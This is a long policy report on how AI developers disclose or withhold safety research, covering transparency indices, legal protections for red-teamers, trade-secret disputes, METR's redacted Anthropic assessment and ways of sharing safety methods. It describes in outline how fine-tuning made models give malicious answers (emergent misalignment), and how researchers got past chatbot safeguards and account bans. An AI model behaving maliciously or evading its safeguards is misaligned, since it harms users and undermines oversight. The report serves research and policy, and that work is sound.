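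It is difficult to compare how much safety research companies publish. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and used an AI model to classify them based on their titles. It cautions against reading much into the differences between DeepMind and the other two, because it compares a list of papers with company blogs. Assigning credit is also hard, because company researchers often co-author papers led by people elsewhere. Counts also leave out papers that companies decided not to publish.

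Academics at Stanford and other universities measure disclosure more directly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives each developer up to 100 points for information about matters such as training data, risks and use. In the first edition, in 2023, the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose from 37 that year to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

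Part of that fall may come from changes in the index. Its compilers revised the questions for 2025. They also had to prepare the reports for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A year earlier, every company had supplied its own report.

The differences between companies' scores are too large to blame on the scoring method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The largest developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. All the companies work under much the same trade-secret law, so the law can't explain why they differ so much in what they disclose.

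Openness and safety don't necessarily go together either. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, yet it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also gave failing grades to xAI and DeepSeek.

The clearest account of a company restricting publication is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher there who couldn't imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

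According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly or pointed out weaknesses in OpenAI's. This matters more for safety than the embargo, because other developers and users need to know about faults. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process tells researchers early what they can publish, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*. The accusations come from current and former staff, most of them anonymous, and outsiders can't check which papers the company stopped.

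A six-month embargo is longer than the four-month gap that Epoch AI estimated between closed and open models. If a company held back a safety method for that long, followers might release models with the same dangerous ability before they could read about the safeguard. The reports don't say that DeepMind delays pure safety papers, but it could easily count a method like RLHF as strategic because RLHF also improves the product.

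### Testing a rival's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of how often models make up facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but got more wrong. Each company learned about weaknesses that its own tests might have missed, and neither had to hand over its weights.

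The exercise depended on permission. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. A company that needs a rival's permission to test the rival's models has a reason to soften its criticism.

Governments and independent testers have less to lose than developers do from sharing safety research. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models to government researchers, who found a series of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The British and American AI institutes also tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with many kinds of outside testers.

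### With weights, with an interface, with neither

| Access | What an outside researcher can do | What gets in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Read and alter the model's internal activity, retrain it, repeat an experiment exactly | The owner's secrecy, and the cost of running a large model |
| Interface | Send prompts, count failures, look for ways past the safeguards, sometimes retrain the model on the provider's computers | Terms of use, account bans, limits on requests, changes to the model |
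| Neither | Read the developer's reports, try its published methods on another model | The developer chooses what to report |

Research on a problem called emergent misalignment used several kinds of access. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid retraining service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers could observe this behavior through OpenAI's service but couldn't look inside GPT-4o to see why it happened.

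OpenAI could study its own model's internal activity, and its researchers found a pattern, resembling a "toxic persona", that controlled much of the behaviour. Meanwhile, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same problem in an open-weight Qwen model and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to misalignment. When they removed it, the bad behaviour largely disappeared, even in versions of the model they had trained on different data. Without published weights, only OpenAI could have done this kind of work, and everyone else would have had to trust its account.

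Interface research has other problems. A group of academics told the US Copyright Office that providers may withdraw or alter a model during a study, or stop showing the probabilities behind its answers. Some don't reveal which model a product uses. The group also submitted a study which found that independent testers concentrate on Meta's models because they can run them on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. Open models therefore get a disproportionate share of outside scrutiny, even when more people use the closed ones.

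### Breaking the rules to test a model

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to commit fraud has to ask it, probably many times and in devious ways. Providers' terms usually forbid this. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended accounts to enforce such terms, but none had sought damages or a court order. Losing an account can still end a project, and a researcher who depends on the same account for other work has more to lose.

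Testers also worried about section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which forbids people to bypass a technical lock on a copyrighted work, even if they don't then infringe the copyright. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's recommendation. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but it may not cover a study of whether a model is racist or produces sexual images of real people.

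Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Others asked the Office to extend it to harmful outputs generally, among them HackerOne, a company that organises outside testing for businesses. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in to stress the value of such research. The Office refused in October 2024, but mostly because it thought the researchers didn't need an exemption. U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers three supposed locks:

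- Accounts. A password system is a real lock, but a banned tester who opens a new account is using a valid password, and most trial courts to consider the point have held that this isn't bypassing anything.
- Limits on requests. A tester who waits between requests is obeying the limit.
- Safeguards in the model. A cleverly worded prompt goes through the system in the same way as any other, and a "near infinite variety" of prompts gets past the filters.

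The Office concluded that the obstacles were the providers' terms and their control over their own services, neither of which an exemption would have removed. In one study that the petitioners cited, researchers left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot out of their main experiment because repeated attempts to get past its safeguards led to suspensions. In another, Midjourney kept the subscription fees of a researcher it had banned several times, and he finished the project by opening more accounts. The Office found no sign that section 1201 had affected either project.

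The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this reasoning because researchers can now quote it if a company threatens them under section 1201. But the reasoning doesn't bind the courts, and it covers only services that run on the provider's computers. A researcher who breaks a phone maker's encryption of a model stored on its phones to study bias may still be breaking the law. Researchers also face a separate risk under the main US hacking statute.

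A later ruling is consistent with the Office's position. Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *dmca 1201* that in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 claim against SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results. Google may refile the claim.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* says that petitions were due in August 2026 and groups the new proposals into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents until 22 February. The Office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider, so the exemption for security research should continue. New exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a researcher who starts a project now will probably finish it before any of them takes effect.

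### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers for testing their models, and not to close their accounts. They argued that the second promise was necessary because researchers who are protected from lawsuits still can't test a model without access to it.

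In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't clearly extend to other kinds of AI testing, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies can adopt to authorise testing in advance. This helps because liability under both section 1201 and the hacking statute depends largely on whether the researcher had permission. But the scheme is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to join.

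Providers reasonably worry that a distiller could pose as a safety researcher. But if providers decided who counted as a researcher, they could turn away their critics. An independent body could instead vet researchers and give providers a list of approved accounts. Providers could still limit how much data each account collects, since a safety test usually needs far fewer answers than training a competing model does.

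## Trade secrets against outside oversight

Researchers who test a public model can learn how it behaves, but not how the developer judged its risks, what the developer's unreleased models can do, or how fast the developer's research is moving. Regulators and invited evaluators can sometimes learn these things, but they usually have to keep part of what they see confidential, so the public gets their conclusions without all the evidence.

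A developer claims confidentiality by marking information as secret, and no official has to approve the label. An evaluator may then see the information under a contract, or a regulator may receive it under a statute. Eventually someone publishes a redacted version.

| Stage | Who can challenge the secrecy |
| --- | --- |
| The developer marks information secret | Employees, if a whistleblower law covers them |
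| An evaluator sees it under contract | The evaluator, as far as the contract allows |
| A regulator receives it | The regulator, though the developer can sue to stop publication |
| The public gets a redacted version | Anyone who can use a public-records law, if the government holds the full version |

Public-records laws offer outsiders limited help. If an agency refuses a request under the US Freedom of Information Act, the requester can sue, and the judge may read the document privately before deciding. But the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision the government hasn't had to show that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The act also doesn't cover a private evaluator's own files.

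### What the laws let developers withhold

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to do so in January 2027. Both put their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. New York amended its act to follow California's closely. The EU AI Act covers many more general-purpose models than either state law.

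| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | What the developer may withhold from the public | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of the risk assessments for each new frontier model | Reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The developer first, then a court if the attorney general sues |
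| RAISE Act | Much the same | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Much the same | The developer first, with a new state office and the attorney general overseeing it |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data, on an official form | Technical documentation on request, and access to the model for evaluations | Detail that the form doesn't ask for | The European Commission, which wrote the form |

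A Californian developer that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So a company can't lawfully redact an embarrassing test result by falsely calling it a trade secret. But the attorney general would have to suspect a false claim from the redacted version. The public can't help much, because California exempts the incident reports from its public-records law.

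The European Commission decided in advance how much the public would learn about AI training data. On its form, developers name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they copied from, measured by the amount of content. They give the size of the data only in broad ranges and disclose little about privately licensed collections. The Commission's AI Office can demand far more, including access to source code, and can seek fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its officials must protect any trade secrets they see. Regulators may therefore be well informed about a model while outsiders can't judge whether the regulators are doing their job.

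### xAI's suit over training data

California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, has no exception for trade secrets. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to develop any generative AI system that Californians can use. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* lists the summary's main subjects, including the data's sources, its intellectual property status, any personal information and the use of synthetic data. Developers already had a reason to withhold some of this information, since copyright owners can use it to sue them.

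xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. It made three constitutional claims, which AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* sets out: that the state was taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. The bill's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, had said the summaries would help consumers compare AI systems. xAI replied that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its training methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

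In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, but found its property claim too abstract to show that the law would expose actual trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI might be able to fix this by describing its datasets to the court under seal. Bernal also thought the law would probably survive xAI's speech claim under the test for commercial speech, which requires a substantial public interest and a burden that isn't excessive, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*.

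Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the ruling denied xAI emergency relief without deciding whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and its brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (quoted in Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Groups supporting California had until 22 July to file briefs, and CAIDP expected the court to rule before the end of 2026. The law stays in force during the appeal.

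Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries. That makes it harder to argue that publishing a summary necessarily destroys a company's trade secrets. It could also mean that a developer can satisfy the law with a summary too vague to be of much use to anyone, including competitors.

### Pesticides, cigarettes and model evaluations

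Two older cases will shape disputes over publishing safety information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered the health and safety data that companies submit to get a pesticide approved. Congress had changed the law in 1978 to let the Environmental Protection Agency publish this data, and Monsanto argued that publication would take its property.

The court agreed that a trade secret can be property and that publication destroys it. But Monsanto's right to compensation depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed it for trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency could publish its data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim over that data. It also had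 no claim over data submitted before 1972, when nobody had promised confidentiality.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) had the opposite outcome. Massachusetts wanted tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and planned to publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court in Boston blocked the plan. The companies had guarded their recipes closely, and the state offered nothing in return except letting them keep selling cigarettes. The judges who ruled against the state didn't all agree on the reasoning, and California courts don't have to follow their decision.

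If a state made developers publish each new model's results on tests of hacking and biological skills, the state would have the stronger case under *Monsanto*, because a developer that tests a model after the law passes knows it will have to publish the results. A developer would have a much better claim over old results that it had given to a government tester under a promise of secrecy. Even then, the usual remedy under *Monsanto* appears to be payment, so the state could still publish the results.

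The developer would answer that Monsanto received a valuable permit, whereas US law has no comparable registration for AI models. The Supreme Court strengthened this reply in 2015, when it held that letting farmers sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can trade for their property. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* because raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A state would presumably argue that a frontier model is more like the pesticide, and any test that found a dangerous ability would support that argument.

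*Philip Morris* would help the developer most if the law covered training methods or the exact mix of data, which resemble a recipe. Test scores are less like one, because a rival that learns a model completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts still doesn't know how to build the model. The public also learns about a danger more directly from scores than from a list of cigarette ingredients. The test questions fall in between, because publishing them would let developers train on the answers and ruin the test. A law that required developers to disclose scores but not questions would be easier to defend.

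A developer could also object to a disclosure requirement on free speech grounds. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech, because those parts forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A rule that requires only a test score is more likely to survive such a challenge than one that requires a developer to say whether a model is too dangerous to release.

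### What Anthropic let METR publish

The best-known example of redacted safety evidence came from a voluntary arrangement, and laws like these wouldn't necessarily have produced it. From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

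Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

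Readers can still see the benchmark analysis, which put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The hidden evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even with that evidence, METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. Readers probably need the hidden evidence less for estimating the size of the speed-up than for judging what caused it and whether it will continue. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and outsiders have little way to check.

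Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If a company's internal measurements show which research directions are working, a rival can skip the ones that aren't. It can also use a list of bottlenecks to decide where to hire. Faster rivals would shrink the leader's lead, and in some models of the race a smaller lead makes everyone less careful. METR's report was about speed, so much of its evidence was bound to be useful to someone who wanted to go faster.

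But the same redactions stop people from checking a claim that affects them, and only Anthropic and METR know whether each one was necessary. For example, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

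The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But disclosing the extra uncertainty seems unlikely to have helped a rival train a model, and the uncertainty mattered for safety because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An evaluator with only the public version would have had much less reason to reach that second conclusion.

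Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. She gives three reasons. Rival companies mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents, outside scientists have different incentives from company staff, and readers who see only conclusions can't tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. She accepts that redactions for IP will limit what evaluators can publish. Her first reason also helps explain Anthropic's caution, because a document detailed enough for a rival to copy a safety practice may also let it copy other things.

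A British parliamentary committee has since tried to see the full report. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the redacted material and the reason for each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused by letter on 4 December. She gave one general reason, that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

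Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He identified the weak point in the company's answer, which is that the danger of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the report, and a committee that kept it confidential wouldn't be publishing it. Anthropic could still worry about leaks or about setting a precedent for other legislatures. Byrne has little leverage, since Commons committees can formally demand documents but have few practical ways to punish a company that refuses, especially an American one.

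### Employees who know what is missing

Staff who have read the full evidence know whether a redaction hides a training method or a danger, but they have usually signed confidentiality agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its exit documents said that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported them.

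The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers some protection. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they sue for taking secrets.

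The immunity has a large gap for AI, because a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. It also doesn't cover telling a journalist or stop an employer from firing the person. SB 53 fills part of the gap by forbidding frontier developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act on the report, and they don't need to suspect a crime. But the rule protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees the danger would have to rely on more general laws.

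The federal immunity wouldn't protect an Anthropic employee who sent the missing METR evidence to Byrne, because it covers reports to American officials and Byrne is a British MP. A worker in the company's London office might have more protection, because British law covers some disclosures to MPs about dangers.

Other protections are broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial danger, even if the company had broken no law, and would stop employers from making staff sign these rights away.

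### Checking without publishing

A secure review room could satisfy Byrne's request. American courts often use this arrangement when one company has to show its source code to another company's experts. The developer puts the material on a computer with no internet connection. Reviewers leave their phones outside and take limited notes, which the developer may inspect before the reviewers leave. A specialist adviser to the committee could read METR's full report this way in a day or two.

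Review rooms work best when everyone agrees on which document matters. The developer chooses which files to put on the room's computer, and a reviewer can't ask for a file without knowing it exists. Reviewers also can't easily rerun an analysis. If the developer can veto their notes, the two sides will argue over what the notes may include instead of what to redact.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can follow up on what they find. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and desks, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should be independent and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

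Even so, evaluators still depend on companies to let them in. Midway through METR's earlier study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A law that guaranteed access would reduce this pressure, as would paying evaluators from a public fund.

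Somebody other than the developer could also judge the redactions. METR has sometimes been able to compare versions, as when Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the company's February report, didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. A regulator or neutral expert could routinely check whether each redacted passage would help a rival build something or would only embarrass the company. The answer won't always be clear, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

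Everyone given access to a developer's secrets is another possible source of leaks, and evaluators have much smaller security budgets than the companies they study. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer can limit this risk by keeping the evidence on its own computers, but it can then see what the evaluators are looking at.

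## Rules that could spread safety methods without spreading capabilities

Regulators and evaluators can read a developer's safety evidence in confidence, but that doesn't get other developers to use its safety methods. Governments and companies have several tools for spreading inventions that their owners would rather keep to themselves, but most come from industries that rely on patents and work less well on secrets.

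### Patent pools and pledges

In a cross-licence, two companies let each other use their patents. A patent pool extends this to a group, and outsiders can often buy one licence that covers everything in it. Calvin and Leung give the example of DVD6C, through which eight holders of DVD patents, including Samsung and Toshiba, licensed manufacturers who would otherwise have had to approach each one. If four owners each ask for 10 and the improver can afford only 25, a pool can solve the problem, because a single seller has a reason to set a total price that the buyer will pay.

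A company can also make a pledge without negotiating with anyone. Google lets others use certain patents if they promise not to sue Google over patents. Facebook tried to add a similar condition to React, its free programming tool, so that users who sued the company over patents would lose their licences. It dropped the plan after developers objected.

An AI patent pool could use the threat of expulsion to enforce safety standards, as Calvin and Leung suggested for ethical ones. But no company appears to have enforced a patent on an AI safety method, so an expelled developer would lose very little. A pool also gives its members permission to use a method but doesn't teach them how. A developer that keeps its best safety method secret has no patent on it to contribute, and the other members can't demand a method they don't know exists.

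A pool would at least do little harm. The patents in it are already public, so nobody would learn a dangerous technique by joining.

### Two episodes of compulsory licensing

A compulsory licence lets others use an invention without its owner's consent, usually for a fee. The TRIPS treaty allows such licences for patents, normally after negotiations have failed. The US government can also use a patented invention without permission, leaving the owner to claim payment, under a 2015 court decision that Calvin and Leung cite.

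In 1956 the Bell System, which dominated American telephone services, settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of all US patents in force. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared them with other patents from the same year and field that had attracted as many citations before the suit began. Inventors cited the two groups at the same rate until 1954, when Bell offered the licences. Over the first five years of licensing, other companies cited Bell's patents an estimated 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6 percent among large, old firms.

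The licences had no measurable effect in telecommunications, the industry the government was trying to open to competition. Bell's operating companies bought all their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Rivals could use the patents but had hardly anyone to sell to. Something similar could happen in AI, because a free licence to a frontier training method is worth little to a company without the chips to use it.

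The other episode began during the First World War, when the United States confiscated German-owned patents. From 1919 it licensed 727 chemical patents to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry that received at least one licence with about 6,900 that received none. American inventors then patented about 20 percent more in the licensed fields. French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, showed no such increase, which makes a general boom in these fields a less likely explanation. The result is somewhat fragile, because when Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main field, the increase was 8 percent and not statistically significant.

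The gains took most of a decade to appear, partly because the patents left out much of what a chemist needed to know. The German company BASF had withheld critical details of the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms took nearly ten years to reproduce it. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug covered by a confiscated German patent. Licences held by Du Pont raised its patenting about four times as much as licences held by other firms did, which suggests that companies learned mainly by making the products themselves.

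Owners who lose control of their patents do not necessarily invent less. Baten, Bianchi and Moser, in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found that compulsory licensing in Germany was associated with 28 percent more invention. Bell, by contrast, did less work building on its own patents, but other companies' extra work more than made up for it. Neither case is a good test of how an AI company would respond. Bell was a regulated monopoly with a fairly secure return, and the German confiscation was a one-off wartime measure. A developer that expected to lose control of every new method might spend less on research or work harder to hide the results.

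### Licensing weights and training methods

A patent licence only gives legal permission to use something that is already public. To get private weights or secret methods, a government would have to order the developer to hand them over. Under the *Monsanto* decision, the US government might also have to pay for them.

Compulsory licensing of weights would spread capabilities much more effectively than safety. Each licensee would receive the whole model and could train away its refusals. Each would also be another target for thieves. If the developer and ten licensees each had an independent 3 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 28 percent. A government could instead require access through an interface. This would help outside researchers much as a safe harbour would, but rivals wouldn't learn how the developer made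 the model safe.

An order to share training methods would be less dangerous if it covered only safety methods, but someone would have to decide which methods count. A separate filter that detects requests for help with biological weapons is easy to classify, because copying it would make a rival's product safer but hardly more capable. An improvement to RLHF is much harder to classify, since it would probably make the rival's model more useful too. Judging by the German patents, a written description might not be enough for a rival to use a method. The developer might also have to provide code, failed experiments and its engineers' time, each of which would reveal more about how it builds capable models.

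Forced sharing of capabilities could also make a race more dangerous, even though it makes winning less valuable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 gave a 40 percent risk of disaster. If forced sharing cut the lead to 0.1 and enmity to 0.3, the risk would rise to 67 percent.

### Buyouts and prizes

A government could buy an invention from its inventor instead of seizing it. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed auctioning a patent to find out what it is worth. The government would then buy the patent for more than that amount and let everyone use the invention for free. It would pay extra because inventions usually benefit society by more than their owners can collect. A few patents, chosen at random, would go to the highest bidder so that bidders take the auction seriously.

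In a simple version, the government pays the inventor twice the second-highest bid in the auction. If that bid is $40 million and the government keeps nine patents in ten for the public, it pays $80 million for each patent and sells one in ten to the winning bidder for $40 million, for an average cost of $76 million per patent.

A buyout can work for a secret too. In 1839 the French government gave Louis Daguerre and the son of his late partner lifetime pensions in return for the secret of the daguerreotype, an early form of photography. The government published the process, which spread quickly to other countries. But Daguerre had also patented it in England, so photographers there had to pay to use it.

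Kremer's auction would be a bad way to price a secret AI safety method. Bidders can't value a method without seeing it, and a rival that has seen it may not need to buy it. Bids also measure commercial value, so a method that improved a model's coding as well as its safety would attract higher bids than one that only stopped the model from helping terrorists. The government would therefore pay the most for methods that spread capabilities.

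A negotiated price could reflect the safety benefit better. In the earlier example of five developers, sharing a method cost its inventor $300 million in sales but saved each developer $160 million in accident costs. The inventor would therefore share it for anything above $140 million. A levy of $40 million on each of the other four would raise $160 million and still leave each of them $120 million better off. Making the levy compulsory would prevent any of them from leaving the others to pay. There is also a good case for public money, because accidents hurt people outside the industry. The main difficulty is that only the inventor knows how much it would lose in sales, and it has a reason to exaggerate.

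The sponsor of a prize sets the price in advance. For example, a government testing institute could offer $50 million for a published method that halves the success rate of attacks on several different models. The institute would have to keep the test attacks secret, or developers could tune their methods to those attacks. Even then, a method might pass the test but fail against new attacks.

Companies would ignore the prize if keeping a method secret was worth more than $50 million to them. That might help here, though it would be a serious flaw in a prize for medicines. The most commercially valuable methods often also improve capabilities, so a modest prize would mostly encourage companies to publish methods that improve safety alone. It would also reward universities and non-profits, which have less to lose by publishing.

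### Protection in return for safety duties

Governments could offer stronger legal remedies against copying only to developers that meet certain safety and disclosure duties. Developers want more help against copying than the law gives them, and governments want safety information that developers prefer to keep private. This idea is an inference from the evidence on distillation and secrecy, not an established proposal.

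The law already makes some intellectual property rights conditional on disclosure. Inventors must publish how an invention works to get a patent, and American employers can win extra damages from an employee in a trade secret suit only if they told the employee about whistleblower protections. Congress could attach similar conditions to a new right to sue over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer could use this right only if it had published its safety test results, given independent evaluators access and described its main safeguards well enough for rivals to adopt them. Regulators wouldn't have to look for violations, because each developer would have to prove its compliance when it sued.

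The bargain works only if developers value the remedy. If a developer sees a 10 percent chance of needing a remedy worth $500 million, the right to that remedy is worth $50 million to it, so it won't disclose a safety method that brings in $100 million. Many developers might rely on hiding their models' reasoning and banning accounts instead. The remedy would also be worth less against distillers in China.

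A careless developer should not lose all protection, since that could make it easier to steal a model with poor safeguards. The conditions should apply to extra damages and new rights, while theft should remain a crime whoever the victim is. Stronger remedies could also increase both the leader's lead and the stakes of the race, so the duties would have to produce enough extra caution to make up for the higher stakes.

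### The Frontier Model Forum

Some competitors already share safety information voluntarily. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

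The agreement tries to separate safety from capabilities by letting recipients use the information only for safety and security. For instance, they can use it to strengthen safeguards, design tests or create training data that fixes a known safety gap. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't describe them.

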